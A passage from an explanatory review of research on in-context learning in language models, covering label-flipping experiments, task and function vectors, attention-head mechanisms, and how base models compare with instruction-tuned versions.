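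In another condition, the prompt named the relevant attributes and their permitted values. The models returned the right rule in at least 81% of cases for the two simpler types of rule. Liu and colleagues then added one wrong value to each attribute's permitted values. The demonstrations still determined the correct rule, so a model could in principle have corrected the mistake. For rules in which one true condition is enough, the models now gave the right rule in at most 38% of cases. A slightly wrong description outweighed 100 or more demonstrations, whereas in de Wynter's experiments a nonsensical description had less and less effect. A plausible error is harder to detect than random words, and stating a rule may depend more on the description than predicting a label does.

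The gap between predictions and stated rules has at least two possible explanations. A model might label a new item by comparing it with similar items in the prompt, in which case it has no rule to state. Or its activations might contain something equivalent to the rule that it cannot put into words. Liu and colleagues also produced the opposite gap by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state rules of the third type. It then recovered 96% of new rules of this type, but the accuracy of its label predictions fell from 64% to the chance level of 50%. Training on both skills together produced 97% correct rules and 98% correct predictions. So training can overcome such models' inability to state a rule, but a correct statement doesn't guarantee that the model's own predictions use the rule.

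### What outputs leave open

These experiments rule out the two extreme accounts. Models can follow flipped or arbitrary labels, so they do more than recognise familiar tasks, unless one counts every relabelling as a familiar task. They can also still do the task when the labels are random, so they do not rely only on the pairing in the demonstrations. Niu and colleagues (2025) also take a middle position in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, arguing that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to a separate algorithm that operates on symbols regardless of their content.

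Behavioural tests are less informative about how the model gets from prompt to answer. Suppose a model answers "A" to "The cast is superb" after many demonstrations with arbitrary labels. It may have represented the task as "A for praise, B for criticism" and applied that to the query. Or it may have copied the label of the most similar demonstration, perhaps "The acting is superb => A", as Chan and colleagues' networks did with handwritten characters. A researcher can make copying harder by choosing queries that share words with demonstrations of the opposite class. If the model still succeeds, it isn't matching words, but it could be matching a more abstract representation of praise, and no set of reviews can distinguish that from applying a rule about praise.

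Accuracy also hides changes in the probabilities behind an answer. If random labels lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, greedy decoding still produces "positive" and the score stays the same. The model has used the labels, but the unchanged score makes it look as if it ignored them. The probabilities would show the change, but many commercial systems return only text.

A change that has no effect is also hard to interpret when a prompt contains the same information twice. If a model gives the same answer with and without its instruction, it may have ignored the instruction, or it may have used the instruction when available and relied on the demonstrations only without it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed and alter the activations at the instruction or the demonstrations while the model runs. Another method is to extract a candidate task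 representation, such as a function vector, and insert it into a run whose prompt mentions no task.

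## Interventions inside the model: how examples become a task representation

To continue the prompt "Japan => Tokyo, Canada => Ottawa, Turkey =>" with "Ankara", a model must combine two facts at the last arrow, that the query is Turkey and that the text lists capitals. Tokyo would also fit a list of largest cities, where the answer would be "Istanbul", but Ottawa would not. The residual stream at that arrow is a list of numbers that researchers can record, overwrite or add to. If numbers recorded in one run change the answer when inserted into another, they contain something the model uses.

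### Induction heads

The simplest known mechanism for using earlier text is the induction head, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head helps predict "Dalloway". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked them to the emergence of in-context learning during training.

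1. In an earlier layer, a head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The vector at "Dalloway" then records that "Mrs" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" gives a high score to earlier positions whose recorded predecessor matches the present token. It therefore copies from "Dalloway" and raises the probability of that name.

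A strict induction head would give wrong answers on the capitals prompt. The current token is an arrow, so the head would copy "Tokyo" or "Ottawa", the tokens that followed earlier arrows. Copying them may help indicate that a city comes next, but some other mechanism must represent the relation between the countries and the cities.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for this relation in the residual stream at the last position. Applied to the example, their procedure works like this:

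1. Run the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "Peru =>", and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer ℓ.
2. Run the model on "Turkey =>" with no demonstrations, and overwrite the vector at the arrow after layer ℓ with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

The recorded vector is the task vector. The first run never mentioned Turkey, so this vector cannot contain the answer "Ankara". If the second run produces "Ankara", the vector must have supplied the task, while the later layers took the country from the position of "Turkey". The method works best in the middle layers. At an early layer, the vector at the arrow contains little information from the demonstrations, and at a late layer it already encodes the answer for Peru.

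*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for success: accuracy with a task vector should be higher than zero-shot accuracy and close to accuracy with demonstrations. The vectors come near this standard on many simple tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 13B on five groups of tasks, including translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Average accuracy was 10.3% without demonstrations, 72.3% with a task vector and 81.5% with four demonstrations in the prompt.

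### Function vectors

A task vector contains everything in the residual stream at one point, whether or not it concerns the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to individual attention heads. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component. For a task *t*, the procedure is:

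1. Run the model on a set Pₜ of prompts with correct demonstrations. For each head *a*, average its output at the last position:

   āₜ = (1/|Pₜ|) × Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, as in "Japan => Ottawa, Canada => Tokyo, Turkey =>". Call such a prompt p̃.
3. Run the model on p̃, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure the rise in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

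   effect(a, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a set to āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

4. Average the effect over many prompts and tasks, and select the set A of heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up the average outputs of the selected heads to get the function vector:

   vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the heads in A

6. Add vₜ to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt that has no demonstrations, such as "Turkey =>".

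If the probability of "Ankara" in the shuffled prompt is 0.10, and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.16, that head has an effect of 0.06 (again with invented numbers). Because the shuffled prompt still contains the same countries, cities and arrows, a head that only carries the information "a city comes next" has much the same output in both prompts, so its effect is small. The heads with large effects are those whose output depends on the correct pairing.

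Todd and colleagues selected the ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest effects, most of them in the early and middle layers. The resulting vectors also triggered the task in ordinary prose that did not resemble a list of demonstrations. Later researchers extracted similar vectors from written instructions.

How well the vectors replace demonstrations depends heavily on the task and the model. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared both methods on four models, extracting each vector from prompts with eight demonstrations. The table gives percentage accuracy for two of the models.

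| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, capital letters | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reversing the input | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, translation | 0.0 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, capital letters | 0.0 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
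| Qwen3 4B, reversing the input | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 43.8 |

The score of zero for translation on Qwen3 4B probably reflects a weakness of the extraction method, since a task vector from the same model reached 43.8%. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model has no representation of a task. The failures on reversal are stronger evidence, because both methods failed on both models.

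### Which heads carry few-shot performance

Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads only partly resemble induction heads, though both copy from demonstrations. Their ten function-vector heads showed the attention pattern of induction heads on the few-shot prompts, but not all of them showed it on other texts with repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, directly compared function-vector heads with induction heads. They identified function-vector heads by scoring every head with the shuffled-prompt test on 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, few-shot performance depends primarily on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, and the relevant heads lie in different layers for different tasks.

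This finding is compatible with that of Olsson and colleagues if the two concern different abilities. Both repeating a name from earlier in a text and working out a task from demonstrations count as in-context learning. A model could need induction heads to repeat the name and function-vector heads to work out the task.

### Contextualisation and aggregation

The extraction procedure averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show how the demonstrations in a single prompt produce a vector. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found two stages, which they call contextualisation and aggregation. During contextualisation, in the lower layers, the vectors at each demonstration take in information from earlier demonstrations. During aggregation, heads in the middle layers bring information from all the demonstrations to the last position.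 Function-vector heads take part in aggregation.

In the capitals prompt, the vector at "Ottawa" can therefore contain information about Japan and Tokyo before any of it reaches the last arrow.

A researcher can test whether the first stage matters by setting to zero all attention between different demonstrations, and between the demonstrations and the query, while leaving intact the last position's attention to all of them. Each demonstration then contributes only what the model can compute from that demonstration alone. Bakalova and colleagues found that contextualisation can improve performance, especially when some demonstrations are ambiguous, but they did not determine how.

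### One vector as a weighted sum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, testing six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights, usually with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. The main results come from Gemma 2 2B, where 20 of the 208 attention heads count as function-vector heads.

They computed a function vector for each single prompt by adding up the outputs of these heads at the last position. They then blocked attention so that the last position could use only the query and one demonstration, and called the result v₁ for the first demonstration, v₂ for the second, and so on. The hypothesis is that

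v(prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Wang and colleagues fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, because a good fit would be easy to get with separate weights for each prompt. The weight w₂, for example, applies to whichever demonstration comes second.

The sums were close to the actual vectors. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was at least 0.925. The mean R², the share of the variation that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. Adding the reconstructed vectors to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vectors gave.

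An attention head's output is a weighted average by definition, but the softmax recomputes the weights for every prompt, so the definition doesn't guarantee that fixed weights will fit. Wang and colleagues also ran two control tests. When they scrambled the dimensions of the single-demonstration vectors and randomly flipped signs, the cosine similarity fell to almost zero. When they used vectors from other prompts for the same task, the similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.80.

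This second control limits what we can conclude from the headline figures, because all vectors for "name the capital" are similar and any mixture of them will resemble the target. Only the improvement from about 0.8 to above 0.9 depends on the particular demonstrations in the prompt. The fit was also weaker in a small test with 20 demonstrations. For capitals in Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity was 0.846 and R² was 0.694, although the reconstructed vector worked slightly better than the actual one.

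### The weight of each demonstration

The fitted weights measure how much each demonstration contributes. The table gives these weights for Gemma 2 2B on five demonstrations, with attention between demonstrations either cut or intact, to show how contextualisation changes them.

| Task | Attention between demonstrations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Cut | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
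| Country to capital | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, with ambiguous verbs | Cut | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, with ambiguous verbs | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the past-tense task, only the second and fourth demonstrations identify the rule, with pairs such as "make => made". The others, such as "let => let", also fit the rule "repeat the word". With attention intact, the two informative demonstrations dominate the sum, and the last demonstration, which otherwise has the largest weight, contributes almost nothing.

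The attention of the function-vector heads changes in a similar way. Wang and colleagues used prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of which were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the heads' attention on the demonstrations, but when the links between demonstrations were cut, their share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an equal share would give.

When every demonstration is clear, contextualisation instead spreads the heads' attention more evenly across the demonstrations in long prompts. Without it, the heads favour recent demonstrations. With ten country-capital pairs, the average position receiving attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that a perfectly even spread would give. With three pairs, there was no consistent shift.

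Behavioural tests left open whether a model copies the answer from the demonstration most similar to the query or applies a representation of the task. A function vector extracted with one query works for others, so it must contain more than a copied answer. Function-vector heads also attend to each demonstration largely according to how well it identifies the task, whereas attention in the gradient-descent constructions depends on how similar a demonstration's input is to the query. Other heads may still copy answers from similar demonstrations.

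The pattern also resembles Bayesian inference over tasks. A demonstration that is equally likely under two tasks should not change the odds between them, and the ambiguous demonstrations often have small weights. But Bayesian evidence adds up, while attention heads average their inputs. Ten consistent demonstrations should make the log odds about ten times as large as one does, but averaging their vectors doesn't make the result ten times as long. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that task vectors in Gemma 3 models generally became shorter and varied less from prompt to prompt as demonstrations were added. In some Qwen3 models, however, both length and variation increased. More demonstrations may therefore make a vector more accurate without making it longer, in which case later layers would have to convert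 that accuracy into confidence.

### Separating where heads look from what they copy

Contextualisation could improve a function vector in two ways. It could direct the heads to better demonstrations, or it could improve the information they copy from each one. An attention head computes these two things separately. Its attention scores come from comparing a "query vector" at the last position with a "key vector" at each position, and what it copies from each position is a "value vector". (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.)

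Wang and colleagues recorded all three from runs with the links between demonstrations intact and from runs with the links cut, and combined them in four ways. Let F(1, 0) be the accuracy of the resulting function vector when the query and key vectors come from the intact run and the value vectors from the cut run, and so on for the other three combinations. The contribution of the query-key route is its average effect under the two settings of the values:

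φ(QK) = ½ × [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ × [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

The formula for the values, φ(V), is the same with the roles exchanged. Suppose F(0,0) is 0.40, F(1,0) is 0.60, F(0,1) is 0.45 and F(1,1) is 0.70. Then φ(QK) is (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225, and φ(V) is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. They add up to the total gain of 0.30.

In the experiments with ambiguous demonstrations, the query-key route contributed at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt format. The value route contributed that much in 56 combinations, and the query-key route also did in all but three of those. Contextualisation thus helps mainly by directing attention to the right demonstrations. Changes in the values sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. On tasks without ambiguity, neither route reached 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations, so contextualisation often made little difference.

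Some of the preference for clear demonstrations remains even without contextualisation. After cutting the links, Wang and colleagues replaced the key vectors of ambiguous demonstrations with those of unambiguous ones from other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. A pair like "make => made" evidently produces a key vector that attracts attention regardless of the surrounding text.

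They also examined what shapes the query vector at the last position by taking it from a prompt in which they had replaced either the demonstrations or the final input. In most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations moved attention towards the ambiguous pairs and sharply reduced accuracy. Replacing the final input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. The exception was capitalising words, where the final input mattered more. Attention also depended more on the final input in the countries and capitals task.

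An exploratory test casts some doubt on the idea that the query vector is a precise task label. Wang and colleagues replaced the query vector with one from prompts whose demonstrations followed a different rule, such as repeating the input or mapping outputs back to inputs. In many cases, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original. The query vector may only need to lie in roughly the right region for the heads to attend to useful demonstrations, since the key and value vectors still come from the original prompt.

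### What a single vector cannot express

Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like a single demonstration made by averaging the real ones. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, which lacks the softmax. If the averaged demonstration has input *x̄* and output *ȳ*, one attention layer predicts the output for a new input *x* as

Wx, where W = ȳx̄ᵀ (up to a constant)

This matrix has rank one, so Wx is always a multiple of the same vector, ȳ. The input x can change only the length and sign of the output.

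To test this limit, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. For example, a prompt may contain "a => A, B => b, c => C, D =>", where the task is to switch each letter's case. A matrix W for such a task must turn *x* into *y* and *y* into *x*. If W has rank one, both *x* and *y* are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number *c*. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so *c* must be 1 or −1, which allows only copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

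The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: task vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to capital letters | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present to gerund ("go" to "going") | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |

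For the letters, the model with the task vector found the right letter but often chose the wrong case. Task vectors did much better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues explain these as the two exceptions. Their explanation for antonyms assumes that a model represents "happy" and "sad" as roughly opposite vectors.

The experiment shows a weakness of task vectors, but the proof covers only linear attention. In an ordinary language model, the vector passes through many nonlinear layers, so an added vector could in principle signal "switch the case" and later layers could carry out the switch. Task vectors may fail on two-way tasks because no single vector can represent such a task, or because the models spread the information across several positions and layers, where this method doesn't find it.

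### Late and partial representations

Li and colleagues studied where in a prompt a usable task representation appears. They marked the questions and answers in the demonstrations with "Q:" and "A:", and extracted vectors at various tokens from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. On most tasks, only the vector from the colon just before an answer restored performance in a prompt without demonstrations. Vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of it, with a few exceptions.

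Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may explain part of this success, but accuracy remained high for tasks with the same vocabulary. Information about the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but the form that can trigger the task appears only when an answer is due. So being able to read a task from a model's activations doesn't show that the model is using that information at that point.

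The vectors extracted before an answer generally improved with more demonstrations, as expected if they combine evidence from all of them. The exceptions were two of the 14 simple tasks, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list of three words. For these two tasks, even with 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave.

Li and colleagues also tested answers with several parts, each requiring a different task. The vector from the colon mostly restored only the first part. Representations of the later parts formed at the commas before them, but inserting vectors at the commas alone did not restore the whole task. When a model has to give an antonym and then a capital, it seems to set up the second task largely after finishing the first. It can do this because the prompt remains in the context and the heads can read it again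 before generating each token.

The method behind these conclusions moves one vector at one layer and position, so it would miss a representation spread over several positions, even if the model had formed it much earlier.

### Operators instead of vectors

Xiong and colleagues try to capture the effect of demonstrations at every layer and at more positions than the last. They start from an identity for a single attention head. Let *u* be its output with the demonstrations in the prompt, and u′ its output when it cannot attend to them. Then

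u = w × u′ + b

Here *w* is the share of attention that remains on tokens outside the demonstrations, and *b* is what the head copies from the demonstrations. If 75% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, *w* is 0.25. With u′ = (4, 0) and *b* = (0, 3), the output is (1, 3). The demonstrations thus reduce the head's original contribution, u′, and add *b*.

Xiong and colleagues make a task operator by averaging *w* and *b* over a set of prompts, then apply the averages in runs without demonstrations. The operator's effect depends on the input because *w* multiplies each head's current output, whereas a function vector adds the same numbers every time. When the task was to reverse the input, operators reached 51.6% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B and 39.1% with Qwen3 4B, close to the accuracy with eight demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.9% without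 demonstrations, 41.7% with a function vector, 75.8% with an operator and 80.1% with demonstrations.

For some tasks, the improvement depended on applying the operator at more positions. In Qwen3 4B, an operator applied only to the fixed parts of the prompt matched the full operator on translation, at 67.2%, but reached only 7.8% on reversal. The demonstrations affect how the model processes the words of the input and of its own answer, and a vector at the last position before the answer leaves out much of this effect.

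The identity explains little because it follows from the algebra and would hold even for a network with random weights, as would Dherin and colleagues' theorem about implicit changes of weights. The informative result is that averages of *w* and *b* work for new inputs. Operators are also much larger than function vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, 24 heads per layer and vectors of 3,072 numbers, an operator for a single position contains 86,688 numbers. An intervention that reproduces more of the demonstrations' effects is weaker evidence that the model has condensed the task into one representation.

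Xiong and colleagues also report that their operator needs both components. With only *w* or only *b*, accuracy on all five simple tasks in Qwen3 4B fell to zero. This result doesn't extend to added vectors in general, since a function vector reached 94.5% on capital letters in the same model.

### Small models and short answers

The largest models in the experiments by Wang, Li, Dong and Xiong and their colleagues have 27 billion weights, and larger models may distribute the computation differently across heads and layers. This kind of work also requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial systems.

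Most of the tasks also have one-word answers because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this is practical: a researcher can usually study a single prediction at a single position. In a longer answer, every generated token changes the context, so the researcher would have to follow the representation from one prediction to the next. A model that reasons before it answers may even write the rule into its context, and later predictions can then depend on that explicit statement as well as on the demonstrations.

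## Written instructions before and after instruction training

In nearly all of these interventions, the task came from demonstrations. Chat assistant users usually write only an instruction, and developers have trained the assistant to respond to instructions. To find out how much of the response comes from that training, researchers give the same instructions to a base model and its post-trained version.

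### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model often continues an instruction without carrying it out. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, say that base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, add further questions, supply background, or answer it badly. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model might follow with "Give me a recipe for cake".

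Continuations that don't answer the request, such as a second exercise on a worksheet, can still be good predictions. Text placed around the request can change the prediction by indicating what kind of document this is. *In-Context Alignment* (2023), which turned the base version of Llama 2 into a chat assistant through prompts alone, put "Question:" before each request and "Here's an example answer:" after it. Bayes' rule explains why this helps, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

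| Kind of page | Probability given the request | Probability that the answer marker follows | Probability given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an answer | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| List of requests | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Forum chatter | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The marker contains no information about tiramisu, but it makes an answer by far the most likely continuation.

Base models follow many short instructions when the prompt has a suitable format. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, the input after "Q:", and a final "A:". The table shows average accuracy, in percent, using the best instruction for each task.

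| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.7 | 87.0 |

Without an instruction, the base models scored 13% to 18%. Post-training added 15 points for Llama 2 but barely one point for OLMo 2. OLMo 2 is an open model, and its developers also released the versions between the base model and the final one.

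The test is easier for base models because the researchers picked the best wordings from a few hundred candidates, and because the answers are so short that a model doesn't have to organise a response or stop at the right point. The base models may also have seen instruction data already, since, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, developers increasingly include it in pretraining.

A frame works only if the model was trained on text like it. Chat systems mark the turns of a conversation with special tokens that rarely or never occur in web pages. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts in this format made the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produce gibberish.

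### Fourteen conversations as a prompt

Longer text around a user's message can also indicate what sort of answer follows. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. In each one, a person asks for help and an assistant answers politely and accurately. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning. The models, built at Anthropic, had 13 million to 52 billion weights.

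The prompt made models more accurate at choosing the better of two responses on about 200 test questions, and larger models gained more. Accuracy rose even on questions about harmful requests, although the assistant in the 14 conversations never refuses anything. Askell and colleagues suggest that larger models better recognise the implicit framing, so they continue the assistant's general character and not just its sentences. This idea reappears in the persona selection model, the hypothesis that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a base model can already write.

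The prompt made small models write worse Python code, but the models with 13 and 52 billion weights wrote better code with it. A prompt with a single conversation was less effective in tests with human raters. The researchers left models without a prompt out of these tests because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or ended their turn properly.

Putting the conversations in the prompt, as a context C, yields the distribution p(X | C), whereas training on them moves p(X) itself towards texts like C. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Training on the list makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, but does not make 64 a likely start to a new text.

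They then found a way to build the effect of the prompt into the weights, which they call context distillation. It trains a new model to minimise

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the fixed set of 14 conversations, X is text from a large corpus, and p_θ is the new model, which is not given C. When the loss is at its minimum, the new model predicts every text as the original would have predicted it after C. On many tests the new model did about as well as the original model prompted with C, although human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

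Context distillation is the clearest case of a change in weights replacing a prompt. The resulting model still predicts text, but always as if that prompt came before the text.

### Three examples and a description

If post-training mostly builds in such an assumption, a base model should already predict most of its post-trained version's answer. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B. They generated the chat version's answers to 1,000 questions by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat version's next token.

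The instruction-trained model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models disagreed most on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal. They usually agreed on words that carried the facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds. They also disagreed more at the beginning of an answer than later.

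These figures overstate how similarly the two models would behave on their own, because the base model is continuing an answer that the chat model began. If the base model chose every token itself, and each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching the chat model's, it would reproduce the first ten tokens in about 8% of cases. A different early token can lead to a different kind of text, such as another question.

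Lin and colleagues then tried to use the prompt to get the right beginning. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before the question. These describe a helpful and honest assistant and give three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Base version, simple template | Base version, URIAL | Official post-trained version |
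|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Ordinary question-and-answer examples raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. The examples in URIAL did better because their answers had a style that graders rate highly, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary.

This near-equality did not hold up well on other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a test that includes a follow-up question in each conversation and is scored from 1 to 10. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, compared with 8.74 for the post-trained version. GPT-4's base version scored 6.50, compared with 8.99. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, on which the base GPT-4 scored 5.04. Adding follow-up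 questions to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the rule for choosing tokens. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repetition, the base version of a later Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the opening questions without examples, and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples fell at higher temperatures, while the post-trained version did well at almost any setting. So post-training also lowers the probability of the many unlikely tokens that can derail an answer.

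Zhao and colleagues varied the examples too, and their results differ from those of Min and colleagues, who found that random labels do little harm in classification. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B got these scores on the opening questions:

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.98 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 2.13 |

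If none of the answers on a page fit their questions, the best prediction is another answer that doesn't fit. Answers alone still helped, so part of what a base model lacks is a sign of what a good answer looks like, rather than how answers relate to questions.

### Training on answers alone

The same holds when a model is trained on the answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,030 answers of an instruction dataset after replacing every instruction with an empty string, so the training never connected a request with its answer. In comparisons judged by a language model, its responses still beat those of a normally instruction-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without this training won 2.4% of the time. The results were nearly the same for an early version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data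 in its pretraining.

The base model already connects requests with answers, but it gives all good answers too little probability. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model, given an instruction, assigns a higher probability to its answer than to the answer to a different instruction. If the instruction had no influence, this would happen half the time. It happened 80.4% of the time in base Llama 2 and 77.4% in the instruction-tuned version.

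Suppose that, after a request for tiramisu, a base model gives a tiramisu recipe a probability of 3%, a soup recipe 0.01%, and other continuations the rest. Training on answers alone might multiply the weight of everything that looks like an answer by 200. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the tiramisu recipe has a probability of 86% and the soup recipe 0.3%. The training multiplied both recipes' weights by the same factor, so the 300-to-1 ratio between them still comes from pretraining.

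Training can have this effect even when the sample answers are unlike the ones users will ask for. After training only on poems and their titles, Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and it wrote ordinary prose when a question called for it. When trained on school math problems instead, it won 23.7%. When trained on chess games, it won 2.1% and answered almost everything with chess moves.

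Hewitt and colleagues then wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the unchanged base model:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x)

Here w is the next token and x is the text so far. The rules make the end marker steadily more likely as a response grows, discourage tokens that the response already contains, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. One change makes "I" less likely, because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with it. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, but the combination won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

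A win rate of 24% is well below parity, and the paper describes only one of its three sample answers as really good. But the experiment shows that a small, general change to the probabilities is enough to expose much of an ability that pretraining produced.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

These experiments do not show whether an instruction and a set of demonstrations produce the same representation of a task. Davidson and colleagues tested this by extracting function vectors from both. The original procedure uses prompts with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative text. The examples replace the instruction "Country to capital city correlation".

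| Replacement | How the researchers chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Each token is about as probable, for the model, as the one it replaces | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Real text | A passage from Wikipedia with about the same length and probability | "A major German defensive position" |
| Another instruction | An instruction for a different task, matched in the same way | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

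Matching the probabilities makes it less likely that a head scores well only because it responds to strange text. The replacements also isolate slightly different things, because an instruction for another task, unlike random tokens or encyclopedia text, still indicates that there is some task. The three methods selected similar heads, and the researchers averaged their results.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote short and long instructions for each task after seeing examples of it. The researchers kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. They followed the original procedure, using 100 successful prompts, 25 uninformative ones and the top 20 heads. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers, in prompts with no instructions or demonstrations.

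Accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With the instructions themselves in the prompt, the two main post-trained Llama models averaged 83% and 85%, so the vector reproduces much, but not all, of an instruction's effect. Davidson and colleagues had not expected the vector to work so well, because people can word an instruction in many ways.

The vectors were much less effective in the base models. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, they had little effect at the standard layer and worked best at a different one. But a model can still follow instructions when its vectors are weak. The base OLMo 2 reached 85.7% accuracy with instructions in the prompt, even though its vectors were less effective than those from its post-trained versions.

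### Do instructions and demonstrations share a mechanism?

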